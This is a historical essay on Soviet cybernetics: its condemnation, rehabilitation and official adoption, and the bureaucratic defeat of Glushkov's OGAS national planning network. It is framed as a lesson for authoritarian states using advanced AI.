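# Soviet Cybernetic Planning and What It Suggests About Authoritarian States Directing Advanced AI

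## What was Soviet cybernetics, and how did the state come to adopt it?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, and in the Soviet Union the word came to cover most computing and mathematical modelling as well. From the late 1950s, Soviet scientists proposed using a national computer network to run the planned economy, in which state bodies rather than market prices determined what each factory made and received. The Communist Party endorsed cybernetics in its 1961 Programme and the state spent heavily on computing, but it never built the network.

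The Soviet Union was an authoritarian state, in which voters could not remove the rulers and no independent court or press checked them. Authoritarian governments now have access to advanced AI, meaning the general-purpose systems of 2025 and 2026 that can carry out long tasks as agents. Many of the hopes and fears about this resemble those people had about Soviet cybernetics in 1961. The Soviet record shows how one authoritarian government dealt with an earlier technology of control, starting with the first hostile newspaper articles about it.

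### How the planned economy worked

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee in Moscow, drew up the economic plans. Ministries each ran a branch of industry, such as steel or chemicals. They oversaw the enterprises, the state's factories and firms, whose directors answered to their superiors for results. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country from the mid-1950s to 1964, replaced most of the industrial ministries with regional councils in 1957, but his successors brought the ministries back in 1965.

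A yearly plan took most of the previous year to make. Gosplan turned the leadership's priorities into provisional targets, and the ministries divided these among their enterprises. Each director replied with a draft plan and a list of the materials the enterprise would need. The ministries bargained over these, added them together and sent them up to Gosplan, which tried to reconcile the totals for the whole country. The government then approved the plan and sent it down as binding orders, sometimes after the year it covered had begun.

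To make the totals agree, Gosplan's staff drew up material balances. A material balance is a two-sided account for a single good, in physical units such as tons:

opening stock + output + imports = deliveries to enterprises + deliveries to households, investment and the army + exports + closing stock

When the uses of coal exceeded the supply, the planner had to find more coal or refuse some requests, and finding more coal meant revising the accounts for other goods. Suppose a ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal, and a ton of coal takes 0.05 tons of steel for rails and machinery. An extra 1,000 tons of steel then requires 800 more tons of coal, which requires 40 more tons of steel, which requires 32 more tons of coal, and so on in ever smaller amounts. A clerk can work this out for two goods in a few minutes, but Soviet planners had hundreds of thousands of goods and worked by hand through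 the 1960s.

*Optimizing things in the USSR*, by the data scientist Chris Said (2016), draws on a 1973 study to describe the shortcuts Soviet planners took. They usually corrected only the immediate suppliers, which in the example above would leave the mines 40 tons of steel short. They kept central balances for about 10,000 of the most important goods, and a factory could stand idle for months because it lacked an input that nobody in Moscow had counted. They also lumped varieties together. Steel tubes came in thousands of types, but the planners balanced a few broad classes by weight. Tube works earned credit by the ton, so they preferred to make thick tubes, and thin ones were always scarce.

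The figures that went into the balances were unreliable for a different reason. Planners favoured taut plans, with few reserves and targets at or beyond the limit of what an enterprise could do, because they believed that pressure drew out hidden capacity. A director who missed the target lost bonuses and perhaps the post. Beating it by a wide margin was hardly safer, since planners usually based the next year's target on this year's result. Directors therefore overstated the materials they needed and understated what their plant could produce, to get an easier plan. The planners knew this and compensated by cutting requests and raising targets, which gave even an honest director a reason to do the same. Kurek writes in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* that officials higher up also forged or exaggerated data to keep their own superiors happy.

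### Feedback and its appeal

Feedback is the use of information about the result of one action to correct the next. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next reading. Wiener and his colleagues thought that living bodies and whole societies regulate themselves in the same way. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch calls the vocabulary they built on this idea "cyberspeak". It described the body as a feedback device, the brain as a logical network, and conversation as a transmission of coded messages. Its great attraction was that biologists, engineers and economists could all use it, and could hope to use the same mathematics.

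In a planned economy, the centre sends down targets, receives reports, and corrects the targets. Soviet "economic cyberneticians" therefore treated national planning as one giant feedback system, and expected that whoever managed its information flows properly could control the economy completely. The media historian Benjamin Peters (2012) points out in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that the idea attracted two groups for different reasons. Scientists who were tired of political interference liked its neutral, mathematical terms. Officials saw it as a way to keep total control of information without the violence Joseph Stalin had used to get it.

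In a 1950 book, Wiener used his own theory to argue that rulers who manipulate a society's flow of information push that society out of balance. He had in mind both Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, and the American senator Joseph McCarthy. Soviet directors, who had good reasons to pad their reports, caused the same problem on a smaller scale, because a feedback loop works only if the reports are true.

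### Condemnation, 1950–1954

In 1949 the Soviet authorities ordered journalists to step up anti-American propaganda. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), the journalists were short of material when *Time* magazine put a computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover in January 1950 with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" In May, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, published an article ridiculing Wiener and the American excitement about thinking machines. Alexander Sergeev, in T-invariant's *How the USSR missed the IT revolution*, notes that Agapov admitted to knowing no details about Wiener and never used the word "cybernetics". Soviet research libraries nonetheless withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation, and apparently only secret military libraries kept copies.

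Other writers took the article as a signal and went further. In 1952 the psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky published "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists" in the same newspaper. A year later an author signing as "Materialist" asked in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), the leading philosophical journal, whom cybernetics served, and answered by pointing to the capitalist world's despair. In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" of American origin, whose adherents wanted to turn the worker into an extension of the machine and to replace thinking people with machines in industry and war. The critics were inconsistent, dismissing cybernetics as a sham while warning that it helped the imperialists build automatic weapons.

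Peters compares these attacks with Soviet ideologists' campaigns in the same period against Mendelian genetics, relativity, quantum mechanics and Linus Pauling's work on chemical structure. He finds nothing in the treatment of cybernetics that was specific to its ideas, and he knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part. One Soviet information theorist recalled that some of the philosophers wrote their denunciations with indifference and even fatigue. Peters concludes that the opposition was "overwhelmingly anti-American in motivation".

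Other historians disagree about parts of this. Sergeev argues that the authorities saw cybernetics as an attempt by technicians to claim a share in running the country, and so as a threat to the Party's monopoly. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, traces such campaigns to an ideology that claimed exclusive rights over ideas, and interprets even the ten or so hostile publications as a directive from the central ideological bodies. Krushanov, in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, questions whether Soviet philosophers persecuted the field at all. Peters's explanation best fits the early 1950s, because most of the critics had never read Wiener's book and so could hardly have feared its implications for government. Sergeev's better fits the economic officials of the 1960s, who understood well how computerised planning might weaken their authority.

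Soviet engineers meanwhile kept building computers because the designers of nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defences needed them. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, shows that scientists were caught between two official slogans, "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it. Staff at one Moscow institute were told to do both. In September 1950 their director said that Soviet computing was ten to fifteen years behind American computing and had five years to catch up. In December 1952 one of the institute's Party leaders told them to remove idealism from mathematics and physics.

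The computer specialists escaped attack by leaving the comparison between brains and machines to the philosophers and treating the computer as purely technical equipment. They wrote "storage" where Americans wrote "memory", and "data" for "information". The editor of the Russian translation of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". The critics accepted the division, and none of them called computers pseudo-machines. Physicists had relied on military need in a similar way in 1949, when they reportedly headed off an attack on relativity and quantum mechanics by pointing to the atomic bomb. But because the specialists had presented the computer as a giant calculator, for several years hardly anyone in the Soviet Union could publicly discuss what it might do for economics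 or biology.

### Rehabilitation, 1952–1958

The defence of cybernetics began inside the same military world. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, was studying military uses of computers at SKB-245, a closed design bureau whose secret library had a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Kitov read it and decided that it was "a serious, important science". He told his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who encouraged him to write an article and promised to put his own name to it. Lyapunov then suggested a third author, Sergei Sobolev, one of the country's leading mathematicians and deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, who had worked on the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. Historians do not know how much of the text Sobolev contributed, but his name mattered more than his writing because few critics would want to accuse a builder of the Soviet bomb of serving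 the Americans.

Getting permission to publish the article took longer than writing it. Kitov and Lyapunov approached *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952, and the editors agreed to publish if the Party consented. Peters suspects that the editors may have expected a refusal and wanted someone else to deliver it. Officials in the Party's science division agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not immediately, and wanted some public lectures first. Stalin died in March 1953, and Kitov and Lyapunov gave the lectures that year and the next. The lectures let the Party test a reversal of its line before committing to it, while the scientists took most of the risk.

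Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev took great care to make "The Main Features of Cybernetics", published in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1955, politically safe. They described the field in abstract mathematical language and used the word "theory" six times in defining it, so that Wiener's "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback". When they compared neurons with electronic switches, they reminded readers to take the comparison "from a functional point of view", which let them avoid discussing whether machines think. They introduced Wiener as a sharp critic of capitalism and quoted only one passage from his work, which said that information is neither matter nor energy and that any materialism must allow for this. A Soviet reader would connect "materialism" with the official philosophy of Marxism-Leninism, so the passage presented Wiener almost as a contributor to it.

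They also turned the charge of disloyalty against their accusers. They suggested that reactionaries abroad might have deliberately surrounded cybernetics with idealistic noise to confuse Soviet scientists and slow them down. If so, the Soviet philosophers who had condemned the field had fallen for an enemy trick. Peters doubts that the three authors believed this, but says that such arguments still won internal battles.

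The article after theirs, in the same issue, came from an unexpected ally. Ernest Kolman was a philosopher and veteran Bolshevik, known to his victims as the "dark angel". He had hounded the founders of the Moscow school of mathematics over their religious beliefs and had defended Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose doctrine drove genetics out of Soviet biology. His support for cybernetics would make lesser critics hesitate to call it heresy. Kolman also gave the field a respectable history, running from medieval and French calculating devices through nineteenth-century Russian mathematicians. He included an engineer, "Odhner of Saint Petersburg", without mentioning that Odhner was Swedish, and presented Wiener as the man who had put an old and partly Russian subject into definitive form.

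Kolman had made a blunter argument in a 1954 lecture. He told his audience it would be a mistake to think the enemy paid for institutes, congresses and journals merely to discredit Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist of conditioned reflexes, because there were cheaper ways to do that. He took American spending as evidence that cybernetics had some use. Four years earlier, American enthusiasm had been the reason for condemning cybernetics, and neither conclusion required anyone to examine the science.

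### Adoption, 1959–1962

A Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared in 1958. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences gave cybernetics an official body, the Council on Cybernetics, under the engineer-admiral Aksel Berg. Berg had been deputy minister of defence in charge of radar, and in 1953 he had asked Kitov for a report on Western computing. In autumn 1959 Kitov proposed a national computer network for civilian use. When Wiener visited Moscow in June 1960, so many scientists came to hear him that some sat on the stairs.

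Berg's council protected many people who had no particular interest in computers. Fields that had suffered under Stalin came back under new names: genetics as "biological cybernetics", structural linguistics as "cybernetic linguistics", and mathematical economics as "economic cybernetics". A geneticist who spoke of codes and information could dispute Lysenko's doctrine without first having to win an argument about Marxism. Gerovitch observes that the cybernetic movement grew more radical as the country moved further from Stalinism. Its leading mathematicians wanted to restate every science as computer models, and so abandon the ideological language of Stalin's time entirely.

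In October 1961 the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in time for the Twenty-Second Congress of the Communist Party. The congress adopted a new Party Programme, whose drafters counted cybernetics among the sciences that would help create the material basis of communism. They promised that cybernetics, computers and control systems would be "widely applied" in industry, transport, research, planning, accounting, statistics and management. Khrushchev told the delegates that it was imperative to use them more widely. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism". Berg announced in 1962 that computers would solve "the problem of continuous optimal planning and control", and that June about a thousand specialists, from linguists to engineers, came to a Moscow conference on the philosophy of cybernetics. Some American intelligence analysts were alarmed because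 they took the speeches for policy.

Policy did not fully match the speeches. The Programme's promise lists fields of use but sets no date and makes no agency responsible for any of them. Gerovitch found that government officials remained sceptical of any radical reform of economic management, because computers that took over economic decisions would threaten the existing hierarchy of power. Officials could delay the proposals without opposing them in public, by reviewing and revising them and reorganising the bodies in charge of them.

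### Absorption under Brezhnev

Cybernetics also weakened from within, because it had no clear limits. Its leading mathematicians could not agree on what it was. Andrei Kolmogorov based it on information, Lyapunov on set theory, and Andrei Markov on probabilistic networks of causes. Igor Poletaev, who had written one of the first Soviet books on the subject, complained in 1964 that it was turning into an all-embracing "science of sciences". In July 1962 Berg drew up a plan to extend the council to practically all of Soviet science, which many of the council's own researchers received coldly, according to the encyclopaedia article *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*. By 1967 the council had sections for transport, chemistry, psychology and justice. Zimirev (2023), a history of the Scientific Council on "Cybernetics", discusses this growth alongside a new fashion in Soviet science policy for "coordination",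 which meant bringing scattered research under common administrative direction. The council had begun as a refuge for unorthodox scientists, but it was becoming useful to administrators.

Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in 1964, and over the following decade the language of cybernetics passed from reformers to officials. Gerovitch's 2002 book *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* attributes this to the language itself. He uses "newspeak" for the ideological idiom of the Stalin years, in which, according to a reviewer for Computing Reviews, people had to justify any public undertaking with all-purpose terms such as "materialism", "formalism" and "reactionary". Cyberspeak began as an escape from that idiom, but its terms were also all-purpose, and officials could learn them as easily as geneticists could. Peters notes that "feedback" could describe the supposed bond between the Party and the masses,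 and "noise reduction" could serve as a technical name for censorship. A minister who wanted to keep things as they were could now speak of optimal control. Gerovitch judges that by the early 1970s cybernetics "no longer challenged the orthodoxy", and he calls the blend of the two idioms "CyberNewspeak".

Peters tells much the same story but draws a different conclusion. He divides it into four overlapping steps, in which Soviet scientific debate rejected, rehabilitated, adopted and adapted cybernetics. At every step he sees the ordinary habits of Soviet public life: ritual denunciation, the search for patrons, the founding of councils, then decline. He refuses to call the outcome a failure because nobody can know what Soviet science would have looked like without cybernetics. That caution is fair for science but weaker for the economy, where the cyberneticians had stated their aims and officials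 stopped them. Gerovitch's account is more useful there because it explains how a government could use a reformer's language fluently and still reject the reform.

Between the dictionary entry of 1954 and the Programme of 1961, cybernetics gained defenders whom it was dangerous or inconvenient to attack, and they persuaded the Party that it would strengthen the state. Wiener's theory hardly changed in that time. Sergeev points out that the persecution of genetics grew out of a struggle within biology, where Lysenko had promised officials wonders and used ideology to get rid of his rivals. Cybernetics had critics outside the profession but no one like Lysenko within it, and its defenders had built bombs and radar. It is impossible to tell how far these alliances would have helped cybernetics under Stalin, because he died before they came into play, and the thaw that followed eased restrictions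 on many sciences at once.

This kind of approval let scientists use the word "cybernetics", publish and recruit, and it put the word into official speeches, but it did not require any ministry to give up information or authority, or even to supply equipment. In 1963 the Academy founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute (CEMI) in Moscow to develop computerised economic management. It began in a few crowded rooms with no computer. Its first, a slow machine with little memory, arrived in 1967, six years after the Programme, and the staff installed it in a local high school because CEMI still had no building of its own.

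## What did the network plans propose, and why was OGAS never built?

Between 1959 and 1962, three Soviet specialists proposed national networks. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, wanted civilian planners to share the armed forces' computers. Aleksandr Kharkevich, a communications engineer, wanted a single system to carry every kind of signal. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kiev, wanted to manage the whole economy through linked computing centres, and his plan became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. The leadership never quite rejected OGAS, but officials redrafted it for seventeen years, and by the end it had lost most of its original purpose.

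### Kitov's "Red Book"

Kitov had come across Wiener's book in a secret library in 1952, and by the late 1950s he was a senior figure at the Defence Ministry's Computer Centre No. 1. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev about the need to develop computers. According to *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), the letter led to a commission under Aksel Berg, which drafted a resolution on making more computers and using them in the economy. The leadership approved the resolution.

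In his second report, that autumn, Kitov asked for much more. Soviet industry made far fewer computers than American industry, so he proposed concentrating computers in powerful centres that the Defence Ministry would build and its officers would keep running. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* describes an underground network whose full capacity the armed forces would need only in a war. In peacetime, the spare capacity could be used for economic problems.

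A Defence Ministry commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky reviewed the report, which colleagues called the "Red Book", and rejected it. According to *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*, a former colleague's memoir on computer-museum.ru, the Party expelled Kitov in June 1960 and he lost his post as the centre's deputy director. The army soon discharged him.

Gerovitch attributes the refusal to the military's dislike of mixing military and civilian work on its own premises, and Malinovsky attributes it to officials' fear of losing power. Neither explanation fully accounts for the severity of the punishment. Kitov had also sharply criticised the Defence Ministry's record on computers, in a document he addressed to the Party's Central Committee, bypassing his superiors. This seems to have been the greater offence, since the Party would probably not have published his later work on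 managing the economy with electronics if it had objected to the idea itself. The historian Aleksei Kuteinikov (2011), whose Moscow dissertation on OGAS draws on declassified archives, lists a 1960 article on the subject by Berg, Kitov and Lyapunov in the Party journal *Kommunist*, and a 1961 chapter by Kitov in *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*.

### Kharkevich's communications system

In 1962 Kharkevich, who directed the Academy of Sciences' institute for information transmission, proposed a "unified communication system" in *Kommunist*. Telephone calls, telegrams, broadcasts and computer data travelled over separate equipment. He wanted to convert them all into one standard signal and send them over common lines, with computers directing the traffic and storing information.

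Kharkevich argued from a rule of thumb that the information a country must handle grows at least with the square of its industrial capacity. If industry doubles, the flow of information at least quadruples, and clerks and telephone operators could not keep up with that for long. He did not propose to change how Gosplan made its plans or who received which figures, so his system threatened fewer people than Kitov's or Glushkov's. But it had no strong sponsor, and he died in 1965 before anyone had built it. Later plans for OGAS assumed that a unified communications network of this kind would exist.

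### Glushkov's design

Glushkov was known for his work in pure mathematics before he moved to Kiev in 1956 to run a computer laboratory, which grew into the Institute of Cybernetics. In January 1982, in the last weeks of his life, he dictated his memories of OGAS to his daughter, and Malinovsky's book includes them. They are the fullest account of the project by a participant, but they come from the man who lost the fight for it. For instance, Glushkov suspected, without offering evidence, that the CIA had planted doubts about computers among Soviet leaders.

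In November 1962 the president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, took Glushkov to see Aleksei Kosygin, then a deputy head of the government and from October 1964 its head. Kosygin approved the idea, put Glushkov in charge of a commission and gave him the right to visit any minister and watch him work. Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration (TsSU), which collected the country's economic data, and long periods at Gosplan, whose staff he found very helpful. In 1963 he visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. He had estimated that the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980 if planners kept working on paper.

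The economist Vasily Nemchinov and his students had already made a rival proposal for large state computing centres in Moscow, Kiev, Novosibirsk, Riga, Kharkov and other cities, where officials would bring their problems and wait for the results. Glushkov thought this out of date. His institute was already processing data sent by a research ship in the Atlantic, so he saw no reason for officials to travel to a computer.

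His own network had three levels. A head centre in Moscow would run the network and serve the government. Below it, 100 to 200 large centres in industrial cities would exchange data over high-capacity lines, fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto one in Moscow. Some 20,000 local centres in factories, ministries and towns would connect to these. There were roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises, so the smaller ones would have shared centres. An official anywhere on the network could consult its data bank after an automatic identity check. The 1964 draft called the system the Unified State Network of Computing Centres. The name OGAS came into use only in the early 1970s, but historians commonly use it for the whole project.

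Glushkov originally planned to replace much of the country's cash with electronic entries in the network, which would also have made illicit income hard to hide. Keldysh advised him to leave this out because it would cause needless controversy, and Glushkov agreed. He sent a separate letter on electronic money to the Central Committee, which discussed it several times but never acted on it. The proposal that went to the government in 1964 therefore did not include electronic money, although popular accounts often describe it as central to OGAS.

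### From the factory to the plan

Kuteinikov's summary of the 1964 draft describes the route economic data would have taken. Suppose a machine-building factory in Kharkov used up a type of steel tube faster than its plan allowed. Under the paper system, Gosplan would have learned this only from the next round of padded requests.

With the network, a clerk would record the stock of tubes and the rate of use once, at the works' own computing centre or at a collecting point it shared with neighbours. The local centre would send the figures to the large regional centre, where a computer would combine them with reports from other enterprises in the region and pass the results to Moscow. The main centre there would use mathematical models of the economy to work out how much tube each mill should make and who should receive it, following the chain from tubes back to steel, coal and ore that Gosplan's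 staff could only partly trace by hand. It would then send new instructions to the mill and the works over the same network.

The network would have changed who controlled information, as well as how fast officials worked. A minister normally learned about an enterprise through its reports, and Gosplan learned about it through the minister. With a common data bank, a planner in Moscow could have looked up the tube stock without asking the enterprise or the minister. According to Kuteinikov, the economist Grigory Khanin believed that scientists with this access would have found the enormous distortions in Soviet economic statistics. The 1964 draft also proposed to release up to a million people from accounting, planning and supply work and retrain them for production. The network could not have guaranteed that the clerk in Kharkov entered accurate figures, but it would have given inspectors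 many more figures to compare with his.

### Two agencies rewrite the plan

Glushkov's commission reviewed the draft first and removed most of the economic content. According to Glushkov, officials burned that part because it was secret, and did not let his institute keep a copy. The network stayed in the draft, but Vladimir Starovsky, the head of TsSU and the network's chief opponent on the commission, still opposed it. He argued that TsSU had been Lenin's initiative, that it was coping well, and that the government already had all the figures it needed. Kosygin accepted this argument.

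Glushkov remembered presenting the project to the government in November 1964. Kuteinikov dates its defeat to a meeting of the Presidium of the Council of Ministers in July 1965. Glushkov may have merged two meetings or mistaken the year. Both agree that the government gave the project to TsSU, the agency that had opposed it, to rework.

TsSU had its own system to protect. Since 1960 it had been setting up offices with punched-card machines in the main towns and regions to do enterprises' bookkeeping, and its version of the network consisted largely of these offices with better equipment. To find out how much computing power it needed, TsSU counted the documents that reached its branches in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, and Nukus, in Central Asia. It assumed 500 operations for each letter or digit and concluded that a computer in each place would have to perform 2,000 operations a second,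 enough to process four characters a second. Glushkov thought the calculation ridiculous because TsSU had assumed that a computer network would only process the existing paperwork.

In autumn 1966 a state commission rejected TsSU's project. Glushkov disliked the project but voted against rejecting it because he wanted the technical work to start. The government then gave the job to Gosplan, which already had its own computing centre. Gosplan proposed that each ministry build a separate system for its own branch of industry, on the theory that these would later join into one. Glushkov recalled that everyone "breathed a sigh of relief" at this proposal.

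Gosplan had a defensible reason for this. The 1964 draft had given each of Khrushchev's regional councils a computing centre, but once the ministries returned in 1965, data had to travel up through dozens of them instead of through regions. Planners dropped the word "unified" from the network's official name, which Kuteinikov takes as a sign that nobody still intended to build a single system. Safronov (2024), in a study of the Academy of Sciences' part in Soviet planning, traces the new planning methods of the late 1950s and early 1960s to a struggle between agencies that included Gosplan. On that view, the arguments over Glushkov's network continued an older contest about who should plan the economy and by what methods.

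### The meeting of 1 October 1970

By the end of the 1960s Soviet leaders had learned that the Americans were linking computers in different cities. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a secretary of the Central Committee, to propose returning to his plan. When Kirilenko offered to create a commission, Glushkov begged him not to, because commissions had ruined every earlier attempt. Kirilenko created one anyway, under Vladimir Kirillin, who headed the State Committee for Science and Technology, with Glushkov as his deputy.

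This time Glushkov concentrated on who would be in charge. He proposed a new State Committee for the Improvement of Management, Goskomupr, with ten to fifteen research institutes under it and direct access to the Politburo, the Party's ruling body. The builders of Soviet rockets and nuclear weapons had been able to go straight to a Politburo member when a ministry obstructed them, and Glushkov wanted the same access. Every member of the commission signed the proposal except Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister. At one session, the Politburo agreed that the country should have OGAS, but it still had to decide how to organise it.

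Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016), which reprints the opening of a book by Benjamin Peters, dates the decisive session to 1 October 1970. Kuteinikov could place it only between 28 September and 8 October. The 1 October date fits Glushkov's memory that Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral, which was held that day. Leonid Brezhnev was at an anniversary in Azerbaijan, so the two men best able to overrule a minister were both absent. Mikhail Suslov, the Party's chief ideologist, chaired the session.

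Kirillin and Glushkov spoke and answered questions. Garbuzov then told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg, which he said had greatly increased egg production. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering a nationwide system. Glushkov laughed, and Garbuzov scolded him for it.

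The meeting then turned to a counterproposal that kept the computing centres but dropped the economic models and reduced the new committee to a department inside Kirillin's existing one. Suslov said that "perhaps we are making a mistake" in not accepting the whole project, but thought it too revolutionary to carry out for the time being. Glushkov warned that the economy would be in such trouble by the second half of the 1970s that the leadership would have to return to the question. The Politburo adopted the counterproposal. Yee (2017), in a review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes the outcome as neither a full rejection nor an approval, and Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, calls it a partial rejection.

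Garbuzov's motive is less certain than his behaviour. Accounts usually say he was defending the Finance Ministry's powers. Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the Central Committee would use the new body to check on the government's economic decisions, and that this had turned Kosygin against it. The story is second-hand, and Kuteinikov cautions that the sources open to him did not reveal the leaders' motives. If true, it would explain why Kosygin, Glushkov's first patron, did nothing to revive the proposal when he returned.

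A few weeks later Kirilenko offered Glushkov the post of Kirillin's first deputy, with responsibility for the reduced programme. Glushkov refused because he thought he would have no power to make the system work and would take the blame when it failed.

### What the Congress of 1971 approved

A government decree of 8 October 1970 turned the Politburo's decision into instructions, and the Twenty-Fourth Party Congress took up the subject the following spring. Accounts differ on what the Congress approved. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote for the agency, says the Congress approved the concept of OGAS, a more ambitious plan than the earlier network of computing centres. Other accounts say it approved only the expansion of local systems.

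The two can be reconciled, because the Congress most probably endorsed OGAS as a distant goal while the money and deadlines went to separate systems in ministries and enterprises. Glushkov confirms that the name OGAS first appeared in public in the proceedings of this Congress. He also recalls that officials tried to strike the word from the documents of the next one, in 1976, which suggests that it had been in the earlier ones. But an aim in a Congress document did not bind anyone to build anything. RAND, the American research institute, observed that the Five-Year Plan adopted that November did not reflect the Congress's emphasis on computers, and that Glushkov himself was calling an overall network premature. To keep the word in the 1976 documents, Glushkov proposed building the ministries' systems first and uniting them in OGAS later, which was close to what Gosplan had wanted in 1968.

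### Twenty billion roubles or a hundred

Some accounts say that Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion roubles and promised a fivefold return. Glushkov himself put the cost at 20 billion roubles over three five-year plans, and the return over those fifteen years at no less than 100 billion. That is also a fivefold return, so the 100 billion in these accounts is almost certainly the return, mistaken for the cost. He expected the programme to pay for itself even in the first five years, when the state would invest 5 billion and get back slightly more.

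Kuteinikov found another pair of cost figures in the archives, 5 billion roubles for the original project and 40 billion for the version officials finally accepted in 1980. The 5 billion may cover only Glushkov's first stage. The eightfold increase came from the concessions to the ministries. The 1964 draft let agencies have their own systems only in exceptional cases, whereas the 1980 version had 200 shared centres, 2,500 for groups of enterprises and 22,500 for individual enterprises.

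Nobody can check the promised return because Glushkov's calculations for it have not been found. Results from the few shared centres the state built give it little support. By the mid-1980s there were 21, and each had produced an average benefit of about 2 million roubles. Even if that was a yearly figure, 200 such centres would have produced benefits worth 6 billion roubles in fifteen years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Glushkov, though, because he expected the gains to come from managing the economy, and these centres did calculations for customers and had no power to manage it.

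### Why the agencies prevailed

Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" (2008) traces how Party and government offices circulated, debated and revised the network proposals, and relates the outcome to the connection between information and power. Kuteinikov, working from the archives, likewise identifies the interests of individual agencies as the main obstacle. The best evidence for this is the pattern of the cuts. In 1964 officials removed the economic models but kept the machines. In 1968 they removed the common network and gave every ministry its own computers. In 1970 they removed the committee that could have given orders to ministries but kept the computing centres. Officials who merely doubted the technology would have cut the hardware first, but these officials were happy to have computers and each time removed whatever would have let others see their figures or make decisions for them.

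In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Peters argues that the American network grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration among researchers, while Soviet institutions competed with each other without rules. As Yee reads the book, the Soviet system suffered from too much flexibility. The October 1970 meeting is a good example. The Politburo had already agreed in principle to build OGAS, and in a strict chain of command the ministers would then have carried out the order. Instead, one minister who had refused to sign reopened the question.

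Gerovitch explains what officials wanted to stop, and Peters explains why nobody could make them give way. Competition alone would not have defeated the project. Soviet rocket designers also competed for money and favour, but their rockets flew because leaders cared about the result and intervened. By contrast, Kirilenko, who was supposed to supervise OGAS, told Glushkov that he could raise a factory's output by five per cent with a speech to the workers, compared with the two per cent OGAS offered.

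### Machines, money and market reform

Poor equipment would have delayed OGAS regardless of the politics. In the mid-1960s TsSU and Gosplan still used mechanical calculating machines of a 1939 type, and Soviet industry made computers for science but none designed for business records. The CIA's contractor notes that the hardware for a national network was not available during the first studies. A census in January 1970 found about 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States. Kuteinikov thinks the network became practical only when factories began to produce a copy of the IBM 360 in the early 1970s. Telephone lines remained poor for much longer.

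A government that wanted the network could have started with a few cities and added others as equipment arrived. In December 1978 engineers did exchange data between computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk. Technical weakness explains why the Soviet Union could not have had 20,000 linked centres by 1975, but not why the Politburo refused to create Goskomupr, a state committee that could have been set up without computers.

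Cost mattered most in 1965. Kosygin asked what the network would cost, and Glushkov admitted that the programme would be harder to manage than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Economists who favoured giving enterprises more independence, among them Evsei Liberman, proposed a reform that Glushkov bitterly said would cost only the paper for the decree. Some of them also distrusted a system that would tighten Moscow's control over every factory. Kosygin chose the economic reform that year.

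After 1970 both explanations are weaker. The leadership was winding down Kosygin's reform and returning to central control, which should have favoured OGAS. Money was also available. According to the CIA's contractor, the state allotted 3 to 5 billion roubles to automated management systems in the first half of the 1970s and 6 billion in the second half, and expected to spend another 11 billion by the end of 1985. The total of 20 to 22 billion over three five-year plans was about what Glushkov had asked for, but most of it went to systems that could not exchange data with one another.

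### The contrast with ARPANET

ARPANET, the American network that had alarmed Soviet leaders, was a much smaller project than OGAS. It began in 1969 with four computers at three universities and a research institute, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it. Peters writes in CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* that its designers wanted leaders and scientists to stay in contact even during a nuclear attack. Charles Herzfeld, who directed the agency when the project took shape, denied this and said the network arose from frustration at how few researchers had access to a powerful computer.

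Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters's book, contrasts the rigid tiers of OGAS with the flexible American design, in which messages could be rerouted around a broken link, and suggests that ARPANET's arrival ended OGAS. This last point doesn't fit the chronology, because news of ARPANET led the Soviet leadership to reopen Glushkov's proposal after several years of neglect.

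The difference in purpose probably mattered more than the difference in design. Universities on ARPANET could use each other's machines while keeping their own budgets, staff and data. No American agency proposed to run the national economy through the network, so no treasury secretary had reason to fear it. Glushkov asked ministries to give up their monopoly on information before they had received any benefit. A network just for scientists might have had a better chance in Moscow, but it would not have helped with planning, the only reason Kosygin was interested.

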